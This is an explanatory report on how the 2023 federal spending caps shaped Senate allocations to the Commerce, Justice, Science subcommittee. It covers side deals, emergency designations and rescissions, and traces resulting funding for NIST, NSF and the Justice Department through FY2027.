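# Federal Spending Caps, Senate Subcommittee Allocations and Funding for NIST, NSF and AI Safety

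## How the 2023 caps became a limit on one subcommittee

The U.S. Congress passed the *Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023* to end a standoff over the federal government's borrowing limit. The Act suspended the limit until January 2025 and, in return, capped most of the spending that Congress approves each year. The caps covered fiscal years (FY) 2024 and 2025 and applied to agencies including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which became home to the US AI Safety Institute, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), a main funder of university research. The Act set one total for defense and one for everything else, with no separate figure for NIST or NSF. The Senate Appropriations Committee then decided how much of each total would go to the subcommittee that funds both agencies.

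The caps covered discretionary spending, which needs a new appropriation each year and pays to run most federal agencies. Mandatory spending, such as Social Security and Medicare, continues under standing law without a yearly vote and makes up most of the budget. The caps limited budget authority, the legal permission to commit money that an agency receives through an appropriation. The resulting cash payments from the Treasury, called outlays, can come years later.

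A fiscal year starts on 1 October of the previous calendar year, so FY2024 began on 1 October 2023. The President sends Congress a budget request, and by 15 April Congress should adopt a budget resolution, an overall plan that never becomes law. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a Washington think tank, Congress has increasingly ignored that step. Twelve appropriations subcommittees in each chamber write one bill each, and the House and Senate must agree on a single text for each bill. If they miss the October deadline, Congress either passes a continuing resolution, which temporarily funds agencies, or lets the agencies without money shut down.

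One of the twelve is the Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS) bill. It funds the Department of Commerce, which includes NIST, the Census Bureau and the weather and oceans agency NOAA (James, 2024, *Overview of FY2024 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*). It also funds the whole Department of Justice, including the FBI, the federal prisons and the Drug Enforcement Administration, as well as NASA, NSF and a few small bodies such as the Legal Services Corporation. Patty Murray, a Democrat from Washington State, chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee in 2023 and 2024, and Susan Collins, a Republican from Maine, was vice chair. Jeanne Shaheen, a New Hampshire Democrat, chaired the CJS subcommittee, where Jerry Moran of Kansas was the senior Republican.

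### The caps and the penalties behind them

Congress capped defense budget authority at $886.349 billion for FY2024 and nondefense at $703.651 billion. Both caps rose by 1 percent for FY2025, to $895.212 billion and $710.688 billion. "Defense" here refers to the national defense budget category rather than a department, which is why a largely civilian bill like CJS includes some defense money.

The Congressional Research Service's *The FRA’s Discretionary Spending Caps Under a CR* (2023) puts the first-year defense cap 3.26 percent above the FY2023 level and the nondefense cap 5.41 percent below it. The Congressional Research Service's *Discretionary Spending Caps in the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023* (2023) cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that the caps reduced projected budget authority by $246 billion over both years, with nondefense programs accounting for 96 percent of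 the reduction. Because the projections assumed growth with inflation, the $246 billion is larger than the cut from existing funding levels.

Sequestration enforced the caps. If Congress appropriated more than a cap allowed, the President had to order automatic cuts, generally of a uniform percentage, across all nonexempt programs in that category, whichever bill caused the excess. Overspending in the CJS bill could therefore have led to cuts in housing or education programs. Funding with an emergency designation did not count against the caps.

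A separate penalty applied to stopgap funding. If a continuing resolution still covered any account on 1 January of 2024 or 2025, both caps would reset to the FY2023 level less 1 percent, or $849.78 billion for defense and $736.45 billion for nondefense. For FY2024, that would have lowered the defense cap by $36.57 billion and raised the nondefense cap by $32.80 billion, though a stopgap bill would still have set the actual amounts. The cuts to enforce the new levels would come at the end of April, and the original caps would return if Congress finished all twelve bills before then. The penalty was therefore mainly a threat to those who wanted a larger military budget. Collins warned the committee in July 2024 that a reset would leave defense 5.1 percent under an FY2025 cap that Collins already considered inadequate.

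The Act also contains totals for FY2026 through FY2029, rising from $1.622 trillion to $1.671 trillion. These are much weaker than the caps for 2024 and 2025 because they don't separate defense from nondefense spending and have weaker enforcement. Sequestration enforced the earlier caps, but only Congress's own procedures for considering budget bills enforce the later totals, according to the Congressional Budget Office (*CBO’s Estimate of the Budgetary Effects of H.R. 3746*, 2023). The Congressional Research Service explains that if Congress has adopted no budget resolution by 15 April, the chair of the House Budget Committee may use the Act's total as the House appropriators' allocation. The House can waive such an allocation in the rule it adopts for debating a bill.

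### From the caps to a subcommittee's allocation

Section 302 of the Congressional Budget Act of 1974 governs how a national spending total is divided among individual bills. Normally, a budget resolution sets total spending, and each committee with power over spending receives a share, called its 302(a) allocation. The Appropriations Committee then divides its share among its twelve subcommittees as 302(b) allocations. The Congressional Research Service's *Enforceable Spending Allocations in the Congressional Budget Process* (2025) points out that an additional dollar for one subcommittee generally means a dollar less for another.

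Congress adopted no budget resolution for FY2024, so the first step in that process was missing. *The Congressional Budget Resolution* (Gorman, 2026) lists the common substitutes as statutory spending limits and "deeming resolutions", which bring budget levels into force as though Congress had adopted a resolution. Section 121 of the Act directed the chair of the Senate Budget Committee to publish a 302(a) allocation consistent with the caps, which left the chair no room to choose other totals. It also gave that filing the force of a budget resolution in the Senate. Sheldon Whitehouse, the Rhode Island Democrat who then chaired the committee, published the allocation on 21 June 2023. *Budget Enforcement Levels* (Whitehouse, 2023) matches both caps to the million dollars.

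The Appropriations Committee divided the money the next day. Its report, *Allocation to Subcommittees of Budget Totals for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023), cites precedents for the shortcut in the Budget Control Act of 2011 and four later budget deals. It also mentions years, including 2010, when the committee had neither a resolution nor a substitute and worked from internal guidance that nobody could enforce on the floor. For FY2025, section 122 gave the Budget chair from 15 April to 15 May 2024 to file. Whitehouse filed on 14 May, and the Appropriations Committee voted on its division on 11 July.

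If a CJS bill exceeded its 302(b) allocation, any senator could raise a point of order on the floor under section 302(f), but the bill could pass unchanged if nobody did. Once the presiding officer upheld the objection, the Senate could not continue with the bill. Most such measures go back to committee, according to the Senate Budget Committee's *Budget Points of Order*. Senators could vote to waive the rule, which during both capped years took three-fifths of the Senate, normally 60 votes. The three-fifths requirement expired on 30 September 2025, the Congressional Research Service reports, and a simple majority has been enough since.

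The same rule covers amendments, which is where an allocation constrains an agency like NSF most. With the bill already at its limit, a senator who wanted more for NSF on the floor had to take the money from something else in the CJS bill, such as the FBI or NASA, or find 60 votes. The senator could not use money from outside the CJS bill. A bill could also face separate points of order if it exceeded either of the two national caps.

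### What the committee chose

For FY2024 the CJS subcommittee received $69.637 billion, with $6.827 billion for defense and $62.810 billion for nondefense. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Allocation to Subcommittees of Budget Totals for Fiscal Year 2025* (2024) gave it $69.235 billion for FY2025, with $6.613 billion for defense and $62.622 billion for nondefense. The subcommittee's share of the nondefense cap fell from 8.93 percent to 8.81 percent.

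The full division of the nondefense total, in billions of dollars, was as follows.

| Subcommittee | FY2024 | FY2025 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Labor, Health and Human Services, Education | 195.231 | 198.655 | +3.424 |
| Military Construction and Veterans Affairs | 135.282 | 129.569 | −5.713 |
| Transportation, Housing and Urban Development | 87.643 | 87.259 | −0.384 |
| **Commerce, Justice, Science** | **62.810** | **62.622** | **−0.188** |
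| State and Foreign Operations | 58.358 | 55.705 | −2.653 |
| Homeland Security | 53.464 | 57.378 | +3.914 |
| Interior and Environment | 37.850 | 37.650 | −0.200 |
| Agriculture | 25.993 | 27.049 | +1.056 |
| Energy and Water | 23.308 | 26.496 | +3.188 |
| Financial Services and General Government | 16.764 | 21.127 | +4.363 |
| Legislative Branch | 6.761 | 7.000 | +0.239 |
| Defense | 0.187 | 0.178 | −0.009 |
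| Total (equal to the cap) | 703.651 | 710.688 | +7.037 |

Only the bottom row comes from the Act. The cap gave the committee $7.037 billion more nondefense money to allocate in FY2025, but the CJS allocation fell by $188 million. If CJS had kept its FY2024 share, it would have received about $63.4 billion, some $0.8 billion more than it did. On the defense side, the national cap rose by 1 percent while the CJS portion fell by about 3 percent. The Act can explain why the committee had so little to divide in both years, but not why CJS received less in FY2025, because the committee was free to divide the total differently.

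These allocations are net of rescissions and other offsets, which lower a bill's official cost, so a subcommittee can fund more than its allocation suggests. For the final FY2024 act, the House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2024 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2024* gives a nondefense allocation of $60.182 billion and nondefense resources of $75.398 billion. Changes between years can also reflect money provided elsewhere. The drop for veterans, for instance, came in a year when the Act itself supplied $24.455 billion through a separate veterans' health fund outside the caps, up from $20.268 billion the year before.

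The caps left each chamber room to set its own CJS allocation. For FY2025 the House and Senate worked under the same two totals, but the Senate's CJS allocation was 11.6 percent below the House's, according to COSSA's *House Passes Twelve Bills through Appropriations Committee; Senate Releases Subcommittee Allocations*, a newsletter from an association that lobbies for social science research. The Senate's allocation for labor, health and education was 6.9 percent above the House's. The CJS gap probably overstates how far apart the chambers were on actual spending, because Senate appropriators already planned to add emergency money on top and the House did not.

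### The votes

The committee approved the FY2024 allocations on 22 June 2023 by 15 votes to 13, along party lines. Government Executive (2023) reported that Murray and Collins had earlier hoped to proceed on a bipartisan basis.

The committee's final vote on 11 July 2024 was 15 to 12, according to Forbes' recording of the meeting, *Senate Appropriations Committee Holds A Markup On Pending Legislation*. Murray first announced 15 to 11, but a senator who had missed the roll call then asked to be recorded as a no. Two Republicans, Shelley Moore Capito and Marco Rubio, were absent. The committee's FY2025 report does not record the vote, but *Senate Appropriators Approve FY 25 VA Spending Bill*, from the Association of American Medical Colleges, also describes it as a party-line vote.

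Collins opposed the allocations both times, and neither time gave the CJS share as a reason. In 2023 the complaint was too little for Homeland Security and the military, as News From The States' *U.S. Senate spending panel sets funding levels for annual bills* reported. Sen. Katie Britt's office's *U.S. Senator Katie Britt Votes Against Senate Democrats’ Proposed Appropriations Levels* (2023) put the cut to the Homeland Security department's base budget at 6 percent. In 2024 Collins listed three concerns:

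- The Defense subcommittee started $2 billion below the President's request, because other subcommittees had received more of the defense total.
- The allocation for veterans followed a request that leaned heavily on balances left over from earlier years.
- The parties still disagreed about which offsets to use to fit under the caps.

CJS had no part in the first of these, as its own defense allocation had gone down.

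Senators could oppose the allocations and still support the bills, because the allocations were Murray's proposal for dividing the money among all twelve subcommittees, while the senior Democrat and Republican on each subcommittee negotiated its bill together. John Boozman, the senior Republican on the veterans subcommittee, told Roll Call (*Senate appropriators ready emergency adds to spending bills*) that Democrats had set the allocations without reflecting Republican priorities, but that he expected the veterans bill to advance anyway. Minutes after losing the allocation vote, Collins moved that bill and two others, on the condition that each stay within its allocation. The veterans bill passed 27 to 0 at the same meeting.

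The numbers could also change. The motion to adopt them let Murray and Collins submit revisions later, and the numbers did not yet include the extra emergency funding the two had agreed on. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, called the exercise "pretend votes" and asked when the committee would settle the real division. Kennedy had a point about the politics, but the allocations were binding on the Senate floor until the committee changed them.

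The CJS bills themselves drew little opposition. On 13 July 2023, three weeks after the party-line vote, the Senate Appropriations Committee approved the FY2024 bill by 28 to 1. Sen. Susan Collins's office praised the result in *Senate Committee Approves FY24 Commerce, Justice, and Science Appropriations Bill*, which gives the bill's nondefense funding as $62.81 billion, almost exactly the June allocation. The committee approved the FY2025 bill by 26 to 3 on 25 July 2024. Its *Senate Committee Approves FY 2025 Commerce, Justice, and Science Appropriations Bill* (2024) lists $67.1 billion of nondefense funding, about $4.5 billion more than the allocation. Six days later, the committee's *Further Revised Allocation to Subcommittees of Budget Totals for Fiscal Year 2025* (2024) still listed the CJS nondefense figure as $62.622 billion.

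## What the Murray–Collins agreements and budget offsets added

The CJS bill that the committee approved in July 2024 could exceed its allocation by $4.5 billion because the committee designated that much of its funding as emergency spending, which did not count against the caps. In recent years Congress has used this designation for some routine agency costs as well as for actual emergencies, according to *The Schumer-Johnson Budget Deal, Explained*, an analysis from the left-leaning Center for American Progress.

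Appropriators can also rescind, or cancel, money that Congress provided earlier. With $10 billion of rescissions, a bill can provide $1.010 trillion under a $1 trillion limit. The savings count in full even if the agency would never have spent the money. Appropriators get similar credit for limiting mandatory programs, and some of those limits are accounting maneuvers with little practical effect.

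### The side deal

President Biden and House Speaker Kevin McCarthy relied on both methods in 2023. Alongside the debt-limit law, they agreed to raise nondefense funding $69 billion above the FY2024 cap, but they left this "side deal" out of the legislation. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Debt Ceiling Deal Squeezes Non-Defense Appropriations* lists its parts:

- $25 billion from changes to mandatory programs
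- $23 billion of funding with an emergency designation, even if it paid for ongoing work
- $11 billion from canceling money in a Commerce Department account
- $10 billion from canceling money that Congress gave the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) in 2022

They planned the same adjustments for FY2025. With the side deal, total nondefense funding for FY2024 would be about $773 billion, roughly the FY2023 level. Without it, programs other than defense and veterans' medical care would have lost $70 billion, or 10.7 percent, a cut that the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities thinks Democratic leaders would probably have refused. The low official cap also let House Republicans claim they had cut nondefense spending to FY2022 levels while the White House claimed something close to a freeze, as Federal Budget IQ's *Discretionary Caps* explains.

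The debt-limit law put $22 billion into the Commerce Department's Nonrecurring Expenses Fund, and the negotiators planned to use half of it as an offset in each capped year. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *How Much Would the Fiscal Responsibility Act Save?* describes the fund as a reserve that Congress could rescind to cover other appropriations. Canceling the money therefore had little effect on Commerce's own programs. The committee, which favors lower deficits, estimated that the side deal and similar adjustments would reduce the law's ten-year savings from $1.5 trillion to about $1 trillion, though it called the estimate rough.

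### The two agreements and the case for them

In July 2023, Murray and Collins agreed to add $13.7 billion of emergency funding for FY2024 on top of the side deal, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Appropriators' Deal To Boost Spending Above Debt Limit Caps*. The Defense bill would receive $8 billion, the Homeland Security and the labor, health and education bills $2 billion each, and foreign operations $1.35 billion, as Roll Call's *Murray, Collins strike deal on fiscal 2024 emergency funds* (2023) reported. CJS accounts would receive only $350 million, presumably through another bill, because the committee had already approved the CJS bill. The $2.25 billion of emergency funding in that bill came from the side deal.

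The FY2025 agreement was much larger, at $34.5 billion, of which $21 billion was for defense and $13.5 billion for nondefense programs. Murray argued that the 1 percent increase in the caps would not cover inflation, then around 3 percent, and would force cuts to services such as housing assistance and medical research. In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Chair Murray Opening Remarks at Full Committee Markup* (2024), she also insisted that any extra money for defense come with money for nondefense needs.

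Roll Call reported that Collins considered the President's defense request "grossly inadequate for the threats we face today." The Senate Armed Services Committee had already endorsed nearly $25 billion more for defense, and Collins wanted the appropriators to follow it. Each senator needed the other's support, which helps explain why the agreement covered both categories. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, called it the best deal Republicans could get.

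House Republicans objected that such additions let Congress spend more than the caps appeared to allow. Tom Cole, the Oklahoma Republican who became chair of the House Appropriations Committee in 2024, promised FY2025 bills that followed the law "with no side deals," according to Government Executive's *Congress is already clashing on FY25 funding as House proposes big cuts* (2024). Roll Call reported that ignoring most of the side deal meant average nondefense cuts of 6 to 7 percent.

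The Center for American Progress, which wanted more nondefense funding, conceded part of this objection, calling the designations "phony" and many of the offsets gimmicks. Still, the law allowed both methods, and Speaker McCarthy, a Republican, had agreed to the side deal. House Republicans also used large offsets. James notes that their FY2024 CJS text proposed canceling $22.025 billion of IRS money, although the IRS gets its annual funding from a different bill. Their objection applied more clearly to the Murray–Collins money, which exceeded what McCarthy had accepted.

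### Which agencies would have received the emergency money

For FY2025, emergency funding raised the Senate's CJS bill from its $69.235 billion allocation to $73.735 billion, the total in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Fiscal Year 2025 Appropriations Bill* (2024). The added $4.5 billion equals a third of the $13.5 billion that Murray and Collins agreed for nondefense programs. A third is the most CJS could have received from that money, since some of the $4.5 billion may have come from the side deal instead. Murray told the committee that appropriators would add money from both sources to the bills. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2025 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2025) lists the emergency funding by account but not by source.

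The table adds up those accounts by agency, in millions of dollars, and compares them with the emergency funding that James lists for FY2024.

| Agency or program | FY2024 Senate bill | FY2024 final act | FY2025 Senate bill |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| NASA | 576 | 700 | 1,212 |
| NSF | 420 | 234 | 973 |
| NOAA | 195 | 100 | 815 |
| US Marshals Service | 214 | 413 | 446 |
| Drug Enforcement Administration | 320 | 328 | 361 |
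| FBI | 100 | 0 | 338 |
| Federal prisons | 179 | 0 | 119 |
| NIST | 50 | 0 | 95 |
| International Trade Administration | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | 0 | 20 | 50 |
| Economic Development Administration | 25 | 30 | 41 |
| State and local law enforcement grants | 100 | 125 | 0 |
| Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives | 71 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **2,250** | **2,000** | **4,500** |

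NASA, NSF, NOAA and NIST would have received 69 percent of the FY2025 emergency money, and the Justice Department 28 percent. Most of it would have paid for ordinary operations. NSF's $973 million was part of a $7.528 billion research account, which would have dropped below its FY2024 level of $7.177 billion without it. NIST's emergency money was all for construction, with none for Scientific and Technical Research and Services (STRS), the account that funds its laboratories and AI work.

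### How a bill could shrink while its funding grew

Rescissions made the total in the FY2024 Senate bill much lower than the new funding it provided. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2024* (2023) puts regular discretionary authority at $71.734 billion, $12.1 billion below FY2023, but James calculates that the bill provided $84.850 billion of new funding, 0.2 percent more than the year before.

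| FY2024 Senate CJS bill | Billions of dollars |
|---|---:|
| New funding | 84.850 |
| Rescissions and similar offsets | −11.787 |
| **Reported bill total** | **73.063** |
| Mandatory funding | −0.385 |
| Other scoring adjustments | −0.944 |
| **Regular discretionary authority** | **71.734** |

The last figure is the sum of the subcommittee's allocation ($69.484 billion after a small revision in July 2023) and the $2.25 billion of emergency funding. The mandatory funding is in the bill but outside the discretionary total. The $944 million is what remains after the other items, and it probably reflects scorekeeping credits. James mentions one such credit, which appropriators receive for limiting withdrawals from the Crime Victims Fund, a pool of criminal fines that pays for victim services.

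Almost all the offsets came from one place. The committee took $11 billion from the Commerce Nonrecurring Expenses Fund, about six weeks after the debt-limit law had put the money there. The remaining $787 million came from:

- the Justice Department's Assets Forfeiture Fund ($500 million)
- its Working Capital Fund ($123 million)
- unspent grants from its Office of Justice Programs ($100 million)
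- Economic Development Administration programs ($25 million)
- federal prison buildings ($19 million)
- community policing grants ($15 million)
- programs to prevent violence against women ($5 million)

The largest offset, the Commerce money, is easy to miss in the committee's summary table. The table deducts it from appropriations, so the line for rescissions shows only the $787 million.

In FY2023 the equivalent offsets came to $1.4 billion. The $10.4 billion increase accounts for most of the apparent $12.1 billion cut, and other scoring differences account for the rest. The CJS allocation looked unusually small partly because the Commerce fund was in the CJS bill, so comparing CJS allocations with those of other subcommittees is a poor guide to how much each set of agencies could spend.

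Comparing the two chambers' totals can be just as misleading. The House Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2025* (2024) gives the House's FY2025 CJS bill a total of $78.288 billion, about $4.6 billion more than the Senate bill's $73.735 billion. But the Senate bill would have given agencies $86.248 billion in new funding, about $4.3 billion more than the House bill's $81.940 billion. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Senate bill rescinded $10.041 billion and the House bill $780 million.

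### What survived the negotiations

Roll Call reported that the FY2024 Murray–Collins money did not reach the final bills because House Republicans held out for the totals in the debt-limit deal. Defense Daily confirmed that the final Defense bill left out the Senate's $8 billion. The final CJS act did contain $2.0 billion of emergency funding, but the CJS bill's emergency money had come from the side deal, which congressional leaders kept in revised form in January 2024.

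House Republican leaders backed away from the original side deal soon after Biden signed the debt-limit law, and the House removed McCarthy as speaker in October 2023. The new speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, announced their agreement on 7 January 2024. Johnson (2024) presented it to House colleagues as $1.590 trillion, the statutory total, but the agreement kept the $69 billion of additions, so overall spending would be $1.659 trillion, as Punchbowl News reported.

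Johnson did change how Congress would pay for the additions. The Center for American Progress works through the nondefense side:

1. Congress would provide $772.7 billion of new funding.
2. Rescissions and other cuts of $53.7 billion would lower the official cost to $719.0 billion.
3. For federal housing receipts, Congress would use the White House's estimate instead of the Congressional Budget Office's, which took off another $2.8 billion.
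4. Emergency designations would cover the remaining $12.5 billion above the $703.7 billion cap.

The $12.5 billion was little more than half of the $23 billion in emergency designations that McCarthy had accepted. Johnson also moved the second year's IRS cut into FY2024, bringing that year's cut to $20.2 billion, and added a $6.1 billion rescission of pandemic relief. The Center for American Progress points out that canceling tax-enforcement money would reduce revenue by more than it saved, so this offset would satisfy the caps but increase the deficit.

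The following month, Murray, Collins and the leaders of both chambers said in a joint statement that six final bills, including CJS, would follow the caps and the January agreement (Senate Republican Leader, 2024). The CJS act does not attribute its $2.0 billion in emergency money to the side deal, but the January agreement allowed for such money and the Murray–Collins additions were gone. CJS emergency money fell by only 11 percent from the Senate bill, while the government-wide amount planned for emergency designations fell by nearly half.

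The subcommittee's regular allocation shrank more, falling about $2.9 billion from July 2023 to about $66.5 billion in March 2024. The Senate Appropriations Committee listed $68.538 billion for CJS that month, but that figure included the emergency money. Negotiators offset more than half of the reduction by increasing rescissions to $13.7 billion, so new funding for agencies was $83.530 billion, only $1.3 billion less than in the Senate bill.

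### The FY2025 continuing resolution

The January agreement did not settle FY2025 funding, and the two chambers never resolved their differences. The Senate committee approved 11 of its 12 bills, but none reached the Senate floor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section-by-Section Summary of the Full-Year Continuing Appropriations Act, 2025*. Congress passed two temporary continuing resolutions, then a third covering the rest of the fiscal year. President Trump signed the third on 15 March 2025.

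The full-year resolution kept most CJS accounts at their FY2024 levels and removed earmarks, the money Congress had directed to named local projects. It provided $82.501 billion in new CJS funding, 1.2 percent less than in FY2024. The Senate's $4.5 billion of emergency additions for CJS never became law. Instead, the resolution carried over the FY2024 emergency designations, with a condition that gave the White House a further say.

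The resolution released emergency money only if the President also designated "all such amounts" as an emergency. Appropriations laws have commonly included similar wording. Read literally, the condition did not let the President choose among the amounts. The Congressional Research Service reports that on 24 March 2025 the White House budget office nonetheless designated only $1.441 billion of the $2.0 billion for CJS, leaving out $559 million.

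The $1.441 billion equals the total emergency money that NASA, the Drug Enforcement Administration and the Marshals Service received for FY2024, so the White House probably approved those amounts and rejected the others, including $234 million for NSF's research facilities. Emergency funding helped Congress fit ordinary programs under the caps, but it left those programs more exposed to a later decision by the President.

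### Toplines after the caps

The caps enforced by automatic cuts ended with FY2025. Republicans had by then won control of the Senate, so Collins became chair of the full committee and Moran became chair of the CJS subcommittee. Cole published revised House allocations in July 2025. In the House Appropriations Committee's *Cole Releases Updated FY26 Subcommittee Allocations* (2025), he tied them to President Trump's agenda and promised savings without "gimmicks."

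The Senate Appropriations Committee approved its own CJS bill that month by 19 to 10, a much closer vote than in either capped year. The committee's *Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2026* (2025) lists $79.711 billion of regular discretionary authority for the bill. Its *FY26 CJS Conference Bill Summary* puts the amount the two chambers later settled on at $78.011 billion. The committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2026* divides that into $6.6 billion for defense and $71.4 billion for nondefense.

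The Senate's FY2026 figure was $10.5 billion above its FY2025 allocation, but much of the increase probably made up for smaller offsets. The side deal had committed all $22 billion in the Commerce fund to FY2024 and FY2025, so appropriators could no longer use it to lower the bill's official cost. The Commerce Department, for example, received only $744 million more in the final FY2026 bill than in FY2025.

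The House Appropriations Committee announced in *Undefeated House Republican Appropriators Go 12 12* that it has approved all twelve of its FY2027 bills. Mike Simpson, the Idaho Republican who chairs the Interior subcommittee, described committee approval as a first step toward lower spending.

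## How science and law enforcement fared in the same bill

The CJS subcommittee funds NIST, NSF and the Justice Department out of one allocation, so more money for the FBI can mean less for research. In FY2024, when the caps squeezed that allocation, regular funding for the Justice Department fell 2.6 percent, while funding for the science agencies, mainly NASA and NSF, rose 0.2 percent. These results don't support the claim that law enforcement crowded out science under the caps. The claim fits the House's FY2027 bill much better, but that bill came after the caps had expired.

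### Funding by agency

The amounts below are regular appropriations in millions of dollars, before any rescissions. Amounts through FY2025 come from James and the Congressional Research Service. Those for FY2026 and the President's FY2027 request come from the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). Amounts for the two FY2027 bills come from the House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* and the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

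| | NIST | NSF | FBI | Justice Department (including FBI) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FY2023 enacted | 1,627 | 8,839 | 11,328 | 38,536 |
| FY2024 request | 1,632 | 11,355 | 11,386 | 41,404 |
| FY2024 Senate bill | 1,448 | 9,500 | 10,885 | 37,957 |
| **FY2024 enacted** | **1,460** | **9,060** | **10,674** | **37,520** |
| FY2025 Senate bill | 1,535 | 9,550 | 10,974 | 38,426 |
| **FY2025 enacted** | **1,157** | **9,060** | **10,674** | **36,967** |
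| **FY2026 enacted** | **1,847** | **8,750** | **10,625** | **37,079** |
| FY2027 request | 854 | 3,963 | 12,530 | 41,887 |
| FY2027 House bill | 1,300 | 7,000 | 11,405 | 38,612 |
| FY2027 Senate draft | 1,100 | 8,800 | 11,500 | no total listed |

The figures leave out supplemental appropriations, which Congress provides on top of the regular annual amounts. The FY2025 row includes emergency money that the White House did not release, probably with $234 million of it for NSF.

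### Justice and science under the caps

The Justice Department's share of new CJS funding fell from 45.5 percent in FY2023 to 44.8 percent in FY2025, while the science agencies' share rose from 40.0 to 41.1 percent. The science figure excludes NIST because it belongs to the Commerce Department.

Most of the Justice Department's 2.6 percent cut in FY2024 came from FBI construction. Excluding that account, the department's funding fell by about 1 percent. The FBI's total funding fell by $654 million, including a $622 million cut to construction, from $651.9 million to $30 million. President Biden's own budget had proposed cutting FBI construction by $590 million. The salaries account, which covers most of the bureau's work, fell only 0.3 percent.

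House Republicans proposed shifting the bill further toward science. James reports that their FY2024 text would have cut FBI funding by 9 percent and raised NSF funding by 9 percent. Their FY2025 bill would have cut the FBI by 3.4 percent and raised NSF by 2.2 percent. The Senate committee's FY2025 bill, which included large emergency additions, would have increased funding for both.

The negotiations over the final FY2024 act provide some contrary evidence. The Senate committee had proposed $9.5 billion for NSF, and the final act provided $440 million less. NSF accounted for 11 percent of the Senate bill but a third of the reduction between the two versions. Over the same months, the two main Justice Department accounts for grants to state and local law enforcement gained $404 million.

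Both of those accounts contained earmarks, according to the Congressional Research Service, so part of the money went to local projects. The FBI got $211 million less than in the Senate bill and the federal prisons got $114 million less, so federal law enforcement did not gain from NSF's loss.

### Which baseline to use

NSF's FY2024 budget was 2.5 percent higher than its regular FY2023 appropriation, but 8.3 percent lower than its FY2023 total, which included a $1.038 billion supplement. Congress passed the supplement as disaster relief, in the same law as the regular appropriation, yet the money went to NSF's main research and education accounts.

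The regular figure is the better baseline for judging whether law enforcement crowded out science, because it reflects how appropriators ranked agencies within the annual bill. A university that wanted to know whether NSF had more money to award would need to include the supplement.

With supplements included, the science agencies' funding fell 4.3 percent in FY2024, while the Justice Department's fell 3.1 percent. Science funding fell more because a large one-time addition ended, not because appropriators moved money to the FBI.

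The President's request is a third possible baseline. In FY2024, NSF received 20 percent less than Biden had requested, the Justice Department 9 percent less and the FBI 6 percent less. These gaps show how far Congress fell short of the administration's plans, but they are a poor measure of cuts, especially as Biden sent the request before the caps existed.

Even the 2.5 percent increase was fragile. Without its $234 million of emergency money, NSF would have ended slightly below its regular FY2023 level.

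### Earmarks inside NIST's budget

NIST's total fell 10.3 percent in FY2024 because its construction account dropped from $462.3 million to $168.0 million. Its research account, STRS, rose 13.3 percent, from $953 million to $1,080 million. James notes that no other Commerce account received more than the President had requested.

The increase is a misleading measure of funding for NIST's laboratories, because about $223 million of the account was earmarks. The Senate Appropriations Committee's list for its own FY2024 bill shows the kinds of projects involved, including $10 million for a materials and steel manufacturing center at Arkansas State University, $5 million for engineering equipment at the University of Washington and $1 million for a coastal academy and hazard laboratory run through a chamber of commerce. NIST had to oversee the earmarked money but could not redirect it to its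 own research.

Without the earmarks, STRS received $857 million under the full-year continuing resolution for FY2025. We can use that figure to separate the earmarks from the rest of the FY2024 account and compare both with the Senate's original plan.

| STRS, millions of dollars | FY2024 Senate bill | FY2024 enacted |
|---|---:|---:|
| Earmarks | 119 | 223 |
| Laboratories and other NIST programs | 902 | 857 |
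| **Total** | **1,021** | **1,080** |

Between July 2023 and March 2024 the account grew by $59 million, but the part under NIST's control shrank by $45 million. Here NIST's research competed with local projects rather than with law enforcement.

The change in laboratory money from FY2023 depends on how much of that year's $953 million was earmarked, which James's account totals do not show. Laboratory money rose in FY2024 if the FY2023 earmarks exceeded about $96 million. If they were smaller, it fell even though the whole account grew by $127 million.

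Earmarks also distort comparisons with the President's request, since administrations do not request them. Without earmarks, STRS received $138 million less than Biden requested for FY2024, although its total was $85 million above the request. Biden's $975 million request for FY2025 would have given NIST's own programs about $118 million more than in FY2024, even though it was nearly 10 percent below the FY2024 total with earmarks.

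NIST's construction account had the same problem on a smaller scale. Of the $168 million in FY2024, $80 million was for projects at other institutions, leaving $88 million for NIST's own buildings. The Senate committee had wanted at least $134 million for safety, maintenance and major repairs.

The Congressional Research Service lists reductions of about $1.2 billion across the CJS bill in FY2025 from removing earmarks, although $125 million of that appears to be emergency grant money that also lapsed. The Justice Department's two grant accounts lost the most, a combined $722 million. This is why Justice funding fell 1.5 percent that year while the FBI's budget did not change.

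Earmarks returned in FY2026. Federal Budget IQ counts more than $1.7 billion of them across the bill, including some in STRS. STRS rose to $1,249 million, $392 million more than in FY2025, but some of that increase paid for local projects. NIST's construction account more than quadrupled, to $386 million.

The same issue makes the FY2027 proposals hard to compare. The House committee's summary lists $1.3 billion for NIST, a 29.6 percent cut. House Appropriations Committee Democrats say the amount is $4 million below the President's request, which would be about $850 million. Earmarks probably explain the difference. The Senate Republicans' figure of $1.1 billion may also exclude earmarks, so the Senate would not necessarily give NIST's laboratories less than the House would.

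### The CHIPS and Science Act

A year before the caps, Congress had promised much faster growth. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 aimed to double funding for science and technology programs by 2027, according to the Senate committee's FY2024 report. The law authorized this funding, meaning that it set up programs and stated how much Congress could later provide for them.

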